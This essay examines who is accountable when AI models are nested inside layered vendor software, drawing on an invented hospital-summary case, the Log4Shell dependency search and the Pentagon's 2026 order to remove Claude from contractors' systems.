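# Who makes the decision when AI models are nested inside layered vendor software

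## How several companies' work goes into one AI output

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence buy a product from a software company, which rents a model that another company trained and a third company may run. The deployer is the organisation, such as a hospital or an employer, that uses the product on real people or tasks. A vendor builds and sells a product that uses a model, and there can be several vendors between a model and a deployer. A model provider trains the model and offers it to others as a service or as downloadable weights, the numbers that training produces. An inference host runs a model on its own machines for other companies, whether or not it trained that model.

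Any of these companies can change what the deployer's staff see on the screen. When an output is wrong, somebody has to work out which model produced it, whose instructions it was following, and whether the model provider's safety tests still apply to the system that was running. Ordinary software has a similar problem with transitive dependencies, which are components that a product contains only because another of its components needs them. The problem is harder with AI because the company behind a model can replace it overnight without changing its name.

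Hospitals already use such chains. Epic, whose records software has a 42% share of the hospital market, uses "a variety of different models through the Microsoft Azure platform" for its note-writing feature, a spokesperson said in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. Another Epic feature summarises a patient's chart. Epic says clinicians use it over 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. The summaries can also cover care the patient received at other organisations, Epic's director of clinical informatics said in Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic incorporates AI into charting*.

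### One summary, traced backwards

In an invented case, a woman comes in for a blood test on Monday. A nurse clicks a button in the woman's electronic record, and the summary that appears includes a rash she once developed after taking amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin. An outside clinic had mentioned the rash in a letter seven years ago. On Thursday, a hospital doctor admits the woman with pneumonia and clicks the same button. This summary, about 150 words long, covers her diabetes, her heart medicine and a recent fall, but leaves out the rash. The doctor accepts it into the admission note.

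The hospital bought the button as part of its records software, and its staff added two sentences of instructions asking for summaries that fit on one screen. The records vendor's software searched the chart, gave each passage a relevance score between 0 and 1, and combined every passage that scored 0.6 or more with the hospital's two sentences and a page of the vendor's own instructions. The hospital and the vendor had each written part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company sends to a model ahead of the user's words and usually hides from the user.

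The vendor's software then sent the whole bundle to an inference host and requested a model by its model identifier, or name. The host's software chose a server, applied settings such as the maximum length and the randomness of word choice, and ran the model. Automatically choosing which model or server answers a request is called routing. The model was a fine-tune, a version of the model provider's general-purpose model (the base model) trained further on medical text. On Wednesday the provider replaced this fine-tune with a newer version under the same identifier. The newer version follows length instructions more strictly, and it left out the rash to fit the summary on one screen.

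| What fixes the output | Who can change it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the base model | Model provider | Model provider; the host holds a copy |
| Fine-tune | Model provider (in other chains, a vendor or host) | Model provider; the host holds a copy |
| Vendor's part of the system prompt | Records vendor | Records vendor; the text passes through the host's machines |
| Hospital's part of the system prompt | Hospital | Hospital and records vendor; the text passes through the host's machines |
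| Retrieved data | Anyone who writes in the chart, outside clinics included | Hospital sees the chart; the vendor's software holds the list of passages it sent |
| Score threshold | Records vendor | Records vendor |
| Routing and settings | Inference host; the vendor for some settings | Inference host; the vendor in part |
| Acceptance by a person | Doctor | Hospital and records vendor |

No party can see every row. The hospital can see its own two sentences, the chart, and the doctor's click. An output record, a log of exactly what ran to produce one output, would need an entry for each row. For this summary, four organisations hold those entries, and three of them don't know of the patient.

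### Three meanings of "making the decision"

If the doctor had read the chart and written the summary by hand, it would be clear who decided to leave out the rash. The doctor's choice caused the omission, and the doctor could have chosen otherwise and would have to explain it. When the summary comes from layered software, these three things are no longer all true of one person or company.

People who ask who made the decision may mean the party whose part, if changed, would have changed the output. If Monday's fine-tune were restored and everything else left alone, the rash would reappear, which points to the model provider. But the hospital and the vendor also meet this test, since the rash would have reappeared if the hospital had not asked for a single screen, or if the vendor's instructions had required every drug reaction. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist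 Dennis Thompson, writing about large organisations, points out that the test only establishes that someone's act was one causal condition among many. Singling out one of them as *the* cause takes a further judgement, often about what we had a right to expect of each party. Comparing Monday with Thursday singles out the provider because only the provider's part had changed.

The test can also fail to identify any company as the cause. Suppose the vendor had also made a change on Wednesday, raising its threshold from 0.6 to 0.7, and the clinic's letter scores 0.65. On Thursday the letter never reaches the model. Restoring the old fine-tune does not bring the rash back into the summary, because the letter still falls below the threshold. Restoring the old threshold does not help either, because the new fine-tune drops the rash. An engineer who swaps one component at a time would clear both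 companies. To fix this, Thompson borrows a rule from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré that counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Under that rule, both companies caused the omission. To establish this, an engineer would need access to both companies' systems at once and would have to run each combination several times, because an unchanged chain can produce different summaries when its settings allow randomness.

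For practical purposes, the records vendor has the power to change the output. It could fix the problem by Friday morning by adding one line to its system prompt. The provider could bring back the old version, but it has many customers and no particular reason to do so for one hospital. The hospital can edit its own two sentences, but it cannot see how the vendor's page of instructions affects them, so the only step it can be sure will work is switching the feature off.

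The patient will want somebody to answer for the omission, and she will go to the hospital, because its doctor accepted the summary and relied on it to treat her. (Whether the law would also let her pursue the vendor is a separate question, which courts have begun to consider in hiring cases.) The three readings of "who made the decision?" therefore lead to the model provider, the records vendor and the hospital. "The AI left it out" and "the doctor signed it" are both true, but neither is much use for preventing the next omission.

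### Many hands

Thompson had described the general problem, known as the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He wrote that so many officials contribute to a government policy in so many ways that it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everyone together, but Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask of each person whether they contributed to the result and whether they acted of their own will.

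The second question allows excuses, and the most likely excuse in a chain of AI companies is ignorance. The hospital did not know that the model had changed. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. In his view, executives who should have known that a kind of mistake was probable are not excused because they could not have foreseen the specific one. By this standard, the hospital's excuse is weaker than it sounds, and the vendor has even less of one. Nobody at the hospital could have predicted Wednesday's switch, but anyone buying summaries from a vendor can expect the model behind them to change at some point and can ask for notice.

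Thompson concedes that after all such blame has been assigned, the harm may still exceed the individuals' wrongdoing. His remedy is to appoint independent, well-informed people in advance to oversee the structure and correct it. He recognizes that these two requirements conflict, as they would here, because the people who know most about how the summary feature works are employed by the vendor.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a more exact definition than everyday usage of what it would mean for any of these parties to answer for the summary. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A vendor that lists its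 models on a web page is being transparent, but this is not enough to make it accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the list. Control is also different from accountability, because orders and incentives can direct conduct without anyone having to explain anything. For example, a model provider whose update alters summaries in a thousand hospitals has a great deal of control, but may never face a question from any of them.

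Bovens, writing about public bodies, sets out four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, or call the person at the top to account and let blame pass down the ranks. It can also hold every member liable for the whole, which he thinks is rarely fair, or judge each person by their own contribution. These approaches are hard to apply to the pneumonia case because those involved do not belong to a single organisation or chain of command, so the hospital's chief executive cannot order the model provider to explain itself.

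Business uses a prime contractor as a substitute for command, making one company responsible for all its subcontractors' work. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing*, warns clients that this arrangement fails for AI products with several suppliers. Customers' audit rights often don't extend to the company that provides the model, and a vendor may disclaim errors from a model it does not control. The remaining option is to judge each party by its own contribution, which seems the fairest course anyway. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) recommends something close to this, dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. But a forum can only do this if it can find out who contributed what, and for the summary that means filling in the whole table as it stood on Thursday.

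### How far each company can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that research on accountable algorithms has mostly looked at one organisation at a time, although several organisations produce these systems and none has overall control. Each company has what the paper calls an accountability horizon: it generally knows the companies it deals with directly, perhaps the ones those companies deal with, and not much beyond. A hospital, for example, knows its records vendor and may know the hosting company, but it generally knows little about the model provider, which is one step further away.

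A model provider also has little idea of the settings in which people will use its model, and a deployer usually lacks access to the model and often to information about its training and testing. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both the making and the use of a system to assess its risks reliably, and they question whether risk assessment suits these chains at all. That may be too strong. The hospital could test the button every week on fifty charts with known drug reactions, without knowing anything about what lies behind it. The test would show that the rash was missing, but not why.

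A chain may also take a different path each time it runs, depending on the data, so its full structure is clear only after the output exists. The larger companies also partly create the horizon themselves. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers whose standard contracts let them change or withdraw a service at will while disclaiming responsibility for what happens through its use. Helen Nissenbaum noticed a similar pattern among software sellers in 1996, when she set out four barriers to accountability for computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, returns to those barriers and examines what machine learning adds.

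Some risks arise only when components from different points in the chain are combined. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives this as one reason why warnings fail to reach the user, alongside commercial secrecy and unawareness. The rash went missing, for example, because a model that keeps strictly to length limits was combined with a request for one screen, and each is harmless on its own. The provider may have tested its new version thoroughly but never with the hospital's two sentences. This matters for any alignment guarantee, which is a claim, backed by tests or training, that a model will behave within stated limits. Cobbe and colleagues note that statistical guarantees may not hold when someone combines the components.

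### What is public

Two recent efforts give some idea of how much an outsider could reconstruct. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps the companies and public bodies involved in AI and the links between them. The team started from 36 model providers, searched Google month by month for news of deals and partnerships from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract each relationship from the pages. They found about 9,700 organisations in over 13,000 documents, and kept the 4,520 that appeared at least three times. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were correct on every point, one had the wrong status, and four could not be verified because the sources were inaccessible.

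The map has acknowledged gaps. It omits private deals, relies mostly on English-language sources, and is most detailed around the large model providers, with coverage presumably thinning out towards the hospitals. About 80% of the links, counted month by month, are each supported by a single document. Because the map contains only published information, it can't show what share of links is missing. Each link records that one organisation supplies another, but not the version of a model or the product that contains it. A hospital could therefore learn that its vendor deals with a certain provider and still not know which model ran on a given day.

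DataGrail, which sells privacy software, reported on 27 May 2026 that 63.6% of AI vendors may not be disclosing their subprocessors, the outside companies that handle personal data on a vendor's behalf (Lovett, *Privacy and AI Trends Report 2026*). The company tracked 2,400 business software products. According to Phippen (2026), in *What Privacy Leaders Are Saying About AI, Enforcement, and the Limits*, DataGrail checked each vendor's data processing agreement, the contract that governs personal data, against the vendor's software connections, its activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and its marketing pages.

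The method is sensible, but the number is less certain than it looks. It is unclear how many vendors it covers. LaCasse's *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* describes all 2,400 as advertising AI, whereas the wording of DataGrail's *Data Privacy Trends 2026* suggests that only some of the 2,400 are AI vendors. Also, a vendor that runs its own model has no outside AI company to name, so its contract would look the same as that of a vendor hiding one. VentureBeat raised this with DataGrail's chief executive, Daniel Barber, for *DataGrail report finds your vendor may be sending data to AI models* (2026). He said he was "very confident" in the result and pointed to the product documents and software connections his staff had examined, but he did not give a count of vendors with their own models.

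The 63.6% figure could also be wrong in the other direction. Barber gives the example of a vendor whose contract names OpenAI while its product documents reveal three other AI suppliers. If the figure covers only vendors that name no outside AI company, as VentureBeat's wording implies, that vendor counts as having disclosed. DataGrail also profits from the worry that the figure causes, as Barber more or less granted. Still, the general finding fits what others see. Anna Westfelt, a privacy lawyer whom Phippen quotes, calls subprocessor lists "often inaccurate and out of date", and Barber told LaCasse it was "quite likely" that vendors do not know everyone their own suppliers use. Even an accurate list would give the hospital only company names, and no information about the fine-tune, the vendor's page of instructions or the threshold of 0.6.

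## Log4Shell and the time it took to find a buried component

Companies were nesting ordinary software inside other software long before they did it with AI models, and they have already been through one very large search for a hidden component, Log4j. Log4j is a free library (ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs) for the Java programming language. It keeps logs, or running records of what a program does, such as who signed in and what they typed into a search box. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit.

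In July 2013 the volunteers accepted a new feature that an outside contributor had written. If the text being logged contained a certain kind of expression, Log4j now looked up a value at the address given in the expression. An attacker could type such an expression into a website's sign-in box. When the website logged the failed sign-in, Log4j contacted the attacker's server, and the website's machine ran whatever code that server sent back. The attacker did not need a password or a mistake by an employee. People called the flaw Log4Shell, and US government analysts gave it a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

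The repair was quick. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden set up to study major cyber incidents, gives the timeline in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. A Chinese security company posted about it on 9 December, and the volunteers released a corrected version the next day. They released three more by 28 December as researchers found further flaws, so an organisation that had updated at once had to update the same machines repeatedly.

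Before staff could return to a machine, they had to know that Log4j was on it. Suppose a hospital buys appointment software. The vendor's programmers used a toolkit to produce letters instead of writing their own code. The toolkit uses a template library, which uses Log4j. The programmers asked only for the toolkit, but when the vendor builds its product, its tools download all three from Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages. Log4j is at depth 3 in the product, and the hospital has probably never heard of it.

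Such chains were normal. Google (2021) found that more than 80% of the Maven Central packages that depended on Log4j did so more than one level down, and a majority did so five levels down. These figures come from Google's first count of 35,863 affected packages. It later cut the count to just over 17,000, about 4% of Maven Central, because only one of Log4j's two main parts had the flaw. Other flaws spread the same way. Ul Haq, Wang and Allison (2025), in *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central*, examined about 4.1 million releases of Java packages and found that only 1% had a known flaw of their own, but 46.8% had one through another package.

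### What organisations told the Review Board

The Board spent 90 days on its review and contacted nearly 80 organisations and individuals. It found that response teams often could not find the flawed code in their own systems. Common scanning methods had trouble detecting Log4j because programmers had packed it inside other components. Log4j's developers could not help either because, as is usual for free software, they had no customer list and did not know who used it or for what. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, tried to make up for this by working with researchers and vendors to compile and publish a list of affected products while the search was already under way.

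The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j. Software bills of materials list a product's components and are meant to help organisations find them, but none of the groups the Board asked about these lists had used one to find Log4j. Many organisations had to wait for their vendors to tell them whether a product was affected and to send an update.

One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response, roughly a year of full-time work for 16 people. This delayed other work, including repairs to other flaws. The figure covers the department's whole response and does not separate the time spent looking for Log4j from the time spent updating it. The Board does not name the department or give comparable figures for others.

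The interviews have other limits. Participation was voluntary, and the Board acknowledges that it did not reach every sector, naming medical devices as one that may have had a different experience. It lists Kaiser Foundation Hospitals among the organisations that did not respond or declined. Many of the participants were security companies and large technology firms, which are probably better at finding buried components than a typical deployer, so the Board's account may understate how hard the search was.

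Later events suggest that finding buried copies of Log4j was hard even under orders. In December 2021 CISA told civilian federal agencies to deal with Log4j within two weeks. In February 2022, hackers linked to the Iranian government used the flaw to break into an unpatched server, and federal officials did not discover this until June, according to SC Media's *Digging into the numbers one year after Log4Shell*. A security researcher told SC Media that many organisations sent a test to their systems and waited only five minutes for a response, though a deeply buried copy might take 24 or 48 hours to send one. The security company Tenable found that the flaw returned to 29% of the vulnerable machines and programs it had tracked after their owners had completely removed it, most often because somebody had added a new system. Tenable sells scanning tools, so it has a reason to publicise such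 numbers, but its explanation is believable because a search can't cover systems that are added later.

The Board was also surprised by how little damage it could find. Attackers tried constantly (the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts per second five days after the disclosure), but exploitation "occurred at lower levels than many experts predicted". The Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. It was cautious about this finding because nobody collects complete data on such attacks and victims mostly choose whether to report them. The Iranian break-in shows how an attack could go unnoticed for months. But the Board looked at classified as well as public information, so it seems fair to conclude that most organisations with Log4j somewhere they didn't know about came to no great harm from it, though they certainly spent time and effort searching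 for it.

### How short delays become long ones

Maven Central records the date of every release, so researchers can measure how long a flaw stays in dependent packages. In *Out of Sight, Still at Risk*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025) measured this for 2,676 flaws and 132,235 projects, using 19 years of releases. For each flaw, they labelled the affected versions of the flawed package as depth 0, the packages that used those versions as depth 1, and so on to depth 10. They counted a package as repaired once it released a version that no longer included the flawed code, directly or through its dependencies.

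They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Here, a package's flaw "survives" until the package is repaired. The method estimates S(t), the probability that a package still has the flaw after t days. On each day that packages are repaired, the estimate is multiplied by 1 − d/n, where d is the number repaired that day and n is the number that still had the flaw just before.

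Suppose ten packages have a flaw. On day 30, two of them release clean versions, so S falls to 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. On day 45, the records for another package end with the flaw still there. That package leaves the count but isn't treated as repaired, so seven remain. On day 60, three of these release clean versions, and S falls to 0.8 × (1 − 3/7), or about 0.46. The median survival time is 60 days, because that is when S first drops to a half or below. The advantage of this method is that it still uses the 45 days of records from the package that left the count.

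Przymus and colleagues found that flaws survived much longer at greater depth:

| Depth | Median days from the flaw's publication to a clean release | Median days for that step alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 62 |
| 1 | 140 | 40 |
| 2 | 334 | 40 |
| 3 | 355 | 41 |
| 4 | 584 | 44 |
| 5 | 676 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,822 | 41 |

The right-hand column hardly changes after depth 0. Programmers deep in a chain are no slower than anyone else, but they cannot start until the people before them have finished.

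Suppose the logging library inside the appointment software has an ordinary flaw, and every company takes the median time for its step. The library's maintainers release a fixed version on day 62. The template library adopts it on day 102, the letter toolkit adopts the new template library on day 142, and the appointment vendor adopts the new toolkit on day 183. Each of the last three steps takes about six weeks, which is hardly negligent, but by then the hospital has been exposed for six months.

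But the observed median at depth 3 is 355 days, almost twice the 183 in this example. One reason is that medians do not add up the way averages do, especially when a few cases take years. Another is that the study measures each step from a package's last faulty version to its first clean one. If there were three more faulty versions of the letter toolkit before the switch, only the wait after the last of them counts. The figure of about 40 days therefore seems to reflect how often packages release new versions more than how quickly programmers react to a flaw.

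Yang-Smith and Abdellatif (2025), in *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven*, measured the reaction more directly. For packages that depended directly on a flawed one, they counted the days from the release of the fix to the dependent package's last version without it. The median was 151 days when the fix came out before the flaw was made public but the package adopted it only afterwards, and 249 days when the fix itself came out after the flaw was made public. With 151 days for each of the last three steps, the appointment software would be free of the flaw on day 515. That overestimates the time, partly because the 151 days begin with the fix, often well before the flaw is published, whereas the 355 days begin with publication. The observed figure does fall between the results of the two calculations.

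Przymus and colleagues summarise their result as about six months of extra exposure for each level of depth, which is a reasonable rule of thumb but no more. Their fitted line for the median is 183 days times the depth, minus 90, so at depth 0 it predicts that the flawed package was repaired three months before the flaw was published. The line explains 95% of the variation among eleven medians, but individual packages vary far more. At depth 3, a quarter of cases ended within 146 days and another quarter lasted more than 971. The team also discarded cases in which the clean release came before the flaw's date, so the medians leave out the quickest repairs. And they assumed that any package containing flawed code was vulnerable, although many never run that code.

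The Log4Shell flaw was widely publicized, but it still took a long time to clear. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that it took 308 days for the share of affected packages with the flaw in their latest version to fall to half. The share fell to 65% in the first three months and much more slowly after that. Packages that used Log4j directly recovered fastest. Programmers were still publishing new versions with the flaw 15 months after the disclosure, and 94% of these versions got it through another package.

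The main reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that 99% of references from one Java package to another specify a single preferred version. If the template library specifies version 2.14 of a component, it will normally keep getting 2.14 until somebody edits the reference, even when corrected versions are available. Programmers specify one version because new versions sometimes break things.

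The most recent download figures suggest that requests for old versions of a component persist for years. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that in 2025 developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times from Maven Central, which Sonatype runs. About 13% of those downloads, or 40 million, were of versions vulnerable to Log4Shell, down from one in four in late 2022. Automated systems may download the same file every time they rebuild a program, so 40 million downloads do not mean 40 million vulnerable products. However, ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* reports a similar share among programs in operation, citing Contrast Security's finding in late 2024 that 12% of Java applications used vulnerable versions. Sonatype's explanation, in ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on*, is that nobody chose these versions recently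 or has decided to replace them.

### Finding and fixing

These studies used the public dates when programmers released clean packages, so none of them measured how long anyone took to find Log4j. The date when a hospital's security team realised that its appointment software contained Log4j is not public, and often nobody wrote it down.

It is tempting to assume that finding comes first and that the time to fix therefore includes it. Often it doesn't. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, followed 832 flaws in Maven packages and identified 1,677 cases in which a project adopted the corrected version. In a sample of those with a written discussion attached, only 7% of the discussions mentioned the flaw. Most projects got the correction in the course of routine updates, and their programmers may never have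 known there was a problem. Projects that had set up Dependabot, an automated service, to propose new versions regularly took a median of 10.4 days to adopt a fix after its release. Those without Dependabot took 110.6 days. (Better-run projects may be the ones that set it up, so the service may not deserve all the credit.)

An organisation can also find a flaw long before it can fix it. Some engineers the Board heard from knew which of their products contained Log4j but had no update from the vendor. They blocked suspicious traffic, deleted the dangerous part of the library by hand, or disconnected the machine.

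The Board's interviews are better evidence of how long organisations took to find Log4j, even though "often could not" is less precise than a median. The 308-day figure does not measure that time. Some organisations knew within hours, and those that never looked may have received a fixed version without noticing.

The difference between fixing a flaw and finding it is even clearer with Java4Shell, a new flaw in Java itself. It became public on 17 November 2026, and corrected versions came out the same day. Two days later, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported attempts to exploit it but no confirmed successes. Organisations could start fixing it at once, but many did not know whether they had anything to fix. Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026) breaks the question into four parts: whether a Java runtime (the program that runs Java software)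 is present and in which version, whether that version includes the flawed code, whether the machine's processor is of the kind that uses it, and whether an attacker's data can reach it. The usual scanners cover the first one or two, and people have to work out the rest by hand. The answers can differ between two copies of the same product if they run on different processors.

More such searches will probably follow. The security company Calif spent about $200 to find Java4Shell by having OpenAI's Codex, an AI programming system, examine Java's internals.

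### Whether the lesson holds for AI models

The hospital's staff could scan their disks for Log4j because a library is a file, although a scanner can miss copies packed inside other files. The model that left the rash out of the patient summary ran on an inference host's machines, and the hospital's computers held only the text it returned. If the staff had scanned every disk on the Tuesday, before the model provider replaced its fine-tune, and again afterward on the Thursday, they would have found no difference.

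Some organisations were in this position in 2021 too. If a vendor ran the software on its own machines, its customers could not scan for Log4j and had to ask. Some told the Board that they were still uneasy after their vendors had reported installing updates. With hosted models, there is a new difficulty because the vendor may be unable to check either. The appointment vendor could search its own product for Log4j, but the records vendor rents its model and has to ask someone else. If the provider changes the model but keeps the same identifier, the records vendor may not realise that it needs to ask.

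The comparison favours AI when it comes to fixing faults. A provider that discovers a fault in a hosted model can replace the model once, and every product that requests it will then get the new version without waiting for a toolkit or template library to put out a release. A hospital four companies away from the provider can get the repair at the same moment as a company that rents the model directly. There is therefore no reason for the delay to grow with depth in such a chain, though that growth was the main finding of Przymus and colleagues.

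This depends on how the vendor requests the model. Google contrasted Java packages, which usually name exact versions, with packages on npm, JavaScript's package store, which commonly accept a range of versions. The next build of a program that uses npm packages picks up the newest acceptable versions, along with any new problems. A model identifier that always leads to the newest model works similarly. It would let the provider repair the summaries overnight, but it is also how the provider's Wednesday update removed the rash. A vendor can protect itself from unexpected changes by requesting a fixed version, if the provider offers one. It then has to notice when a correction comes out and switch to it, which Java programmers are slow to do.

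Depth matters again when companies hold their own copies of a model. When a provider corrects a downloadable model, the copies that inference hosts have already installed do not change. A fine-tune of a faulty base model may keep the fault until somebody makes a new one from the corrected base, and anyone who has built on that fine-tune has to wait for the replacement. These delays follow one another, as they do in Maven. The figure of six months per step applies to Java packages, though, and nothing suggests that models would take the same time.

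Replacing a summary model may not fix the problem, even if the replacement is instant. An engineer who sees Log4j 2.17.1 installed can stop worrying about the Log4Shell flaw, because that version does not contain it. The engineer cannot get the same assurance from a summary model's version number, since the provider's tests may not have covered the hospital's own instructions.

The harm also differs, because Log4Shell hurt an organisation only if an attacker exploited it, whereas a model that leaves out drug reactions can do damage every day that doctors use it. Fewer attacks succeeded in 2021 than experts had feared, which is some comfort to organisations that took a year to find Log4Shell, but it is no reason to be relaxed about a faulty model.

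The main similarity to Log4Shell is the difficulty of finding what is affected, and a quick fix does not remove it. Suppose the provider corrects the summary model on the following Monday. The new summaries are fine, but doctors have already accepted five days of faulty ones into patients' notes, and somebody has to find them. Log4j had a similar problem, because updating the library did not remove an intruder who had already got in. Security teams could at least search their own machines for traces, but nothing on the hospital's machines shows which version of the model wrote each of its thousands of similar-looking summaries. The lack of such a record would also be a problem if the hospital had to stop using a particular company's model altogether, as the Pentagon's order to find and remove Claude required.

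## The Pentagon's order to find and remove Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon told its staff and contractors to find and remove every product in their defence work made by Anthropic, the AI company that trains the Claude models. The order grew out of a dispute over contract terms, and nobody had found a flaw in Claude like the one in Log4j. But contractors had much the same job as security teams had in 2021, because they needed to know whether their software relied on something they might never have bought themselves.

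Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who sets the limits on military use of a model. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (2026) that the Pentagon believed no vendor should "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical capability.

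Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before. He used two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August, held that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendors. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its own and its contractors'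 systems was a national-security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree.

### Seven months of moving deadlines

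The Pentagon changed the deadline for removing Claude more than once. Most of the timeline comes from memos obtained for Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Removal due |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban, with six months to comply | 27 August |
| 6 March | Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, sets a limit of 180 days | 2 September |
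| 2 April | Davies reissues the memo with a new 180 days | 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order, less than a page long | No separate date reported |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory notifies its contractors and asks them to report all use by 1 August | 1 September |

Davies's two memos were almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". She sent it a week after the California court provisionally blocked one of the designations, so legal caution may explain the change.

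The Air Force took seven weeks to turn Davies's second memo into an order, and its research laboratory took another seven to send the July notice. By then, 98 of the 180 days had passed. A contractor that first learned of the requirement from this notice had to find Claude within 23 days and remove it within 54. The laboratory had set its removal date four weeks before the 180-day deadline to leave time for paperwork. Some contractors had more warning because they had received an earlier notice, and the laboratory told those who had already answered it to ignore the July one.

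The 214 days between Hegseth's announcement and the final deadline therefore don't measure how long anyone took to find Claude. A company could have listed every use of Claude in its first week and then done nothing until September. Officials spent much of that time passing instructions down the hierarchy, and contractors and staff also had reasons to wait. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to "slow-roll" the removal, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle, Air Force Times reported, and some Pentagon staff were delaying because they preferred Claude to the alternatives. The California ruling arrived five days before the laboratory's removal date. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a week later a senior Pentagon official had to confirm that the ban still stood.

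### Asking down the chain

The Pentagon relied on contractors to report on themselves through an online form. Davies gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify full compliance by the final deadline. She told officials to deal first with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes a standard contract clause that requires a contractor to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it supplied the banned company's products to the government or used them to perform the contract. If it did, it must report this within three business days and submit a plan for correcting it within ten. Contractors must put the same clause into their subcontracts, so the duty passes to every company further down the supply chain.

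In a hypothetical case, a company sells the laboratory a program for scheduling repairs to test equipment. The program's search box, which answers technicians' questions about the manuals, comes from a second vendor. That vendor rents its language software from a third, which sends some of the questions to Claude. The first company has no account with Anthropic. When the laboratory's notice arrives on 9 July, the company writes to the search vendor, which writes to its own supplier. If each takes two weeks to answer, the company learns about Claude on 6 August, five days after its report was due. It could not have asked both vendors at once, because it did not know the third vendor existed.

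In principle, the clause avoids this by requiring each subcontractor to do its own search. But the third vendor may not know that its service is part of an Air Force product, and so have no reason to search. A model provider can correct a hosted model for everyone at once, but finding out who uses it may still take longer with each added layer of vendors.

The third vendor at least knows that it uses Claude, because it has an account and pays for it. With Log4j, companies often did not know that the software was inside products they had built. Companies that used Claude directly seem to have reacted quickly. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by one investor, J2 Ventures, had cut back their use of Claude for defence work and were replacing it. That account comes from the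 investor, and start-ups have fewer products to check than a large contractor, but it suggests that finding direct uses was not the hard part.

Davies would consider exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical activities with no workable alternative, and the Pentagon unit asking for one had to submit a plan for managing the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, still expected "a flurry of waiver requests" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*).

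### Why contractors could not be sure

Turner read the exemptions as an admission that most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. His colleague Alex Major similarly wrote in a summary published by their firm, McCarter & English, that "you can't manage what you haven't found." The firm advises contractors on such problems, so it has some interest in their looking difficult, but Breaking Defense reached the same conclusion. Software companies subcontract to one another and form partnerships, so users may not be able to tell that an application relies on Anthropic. The product description may not help, since vendors do not always name the base model their AI uses.

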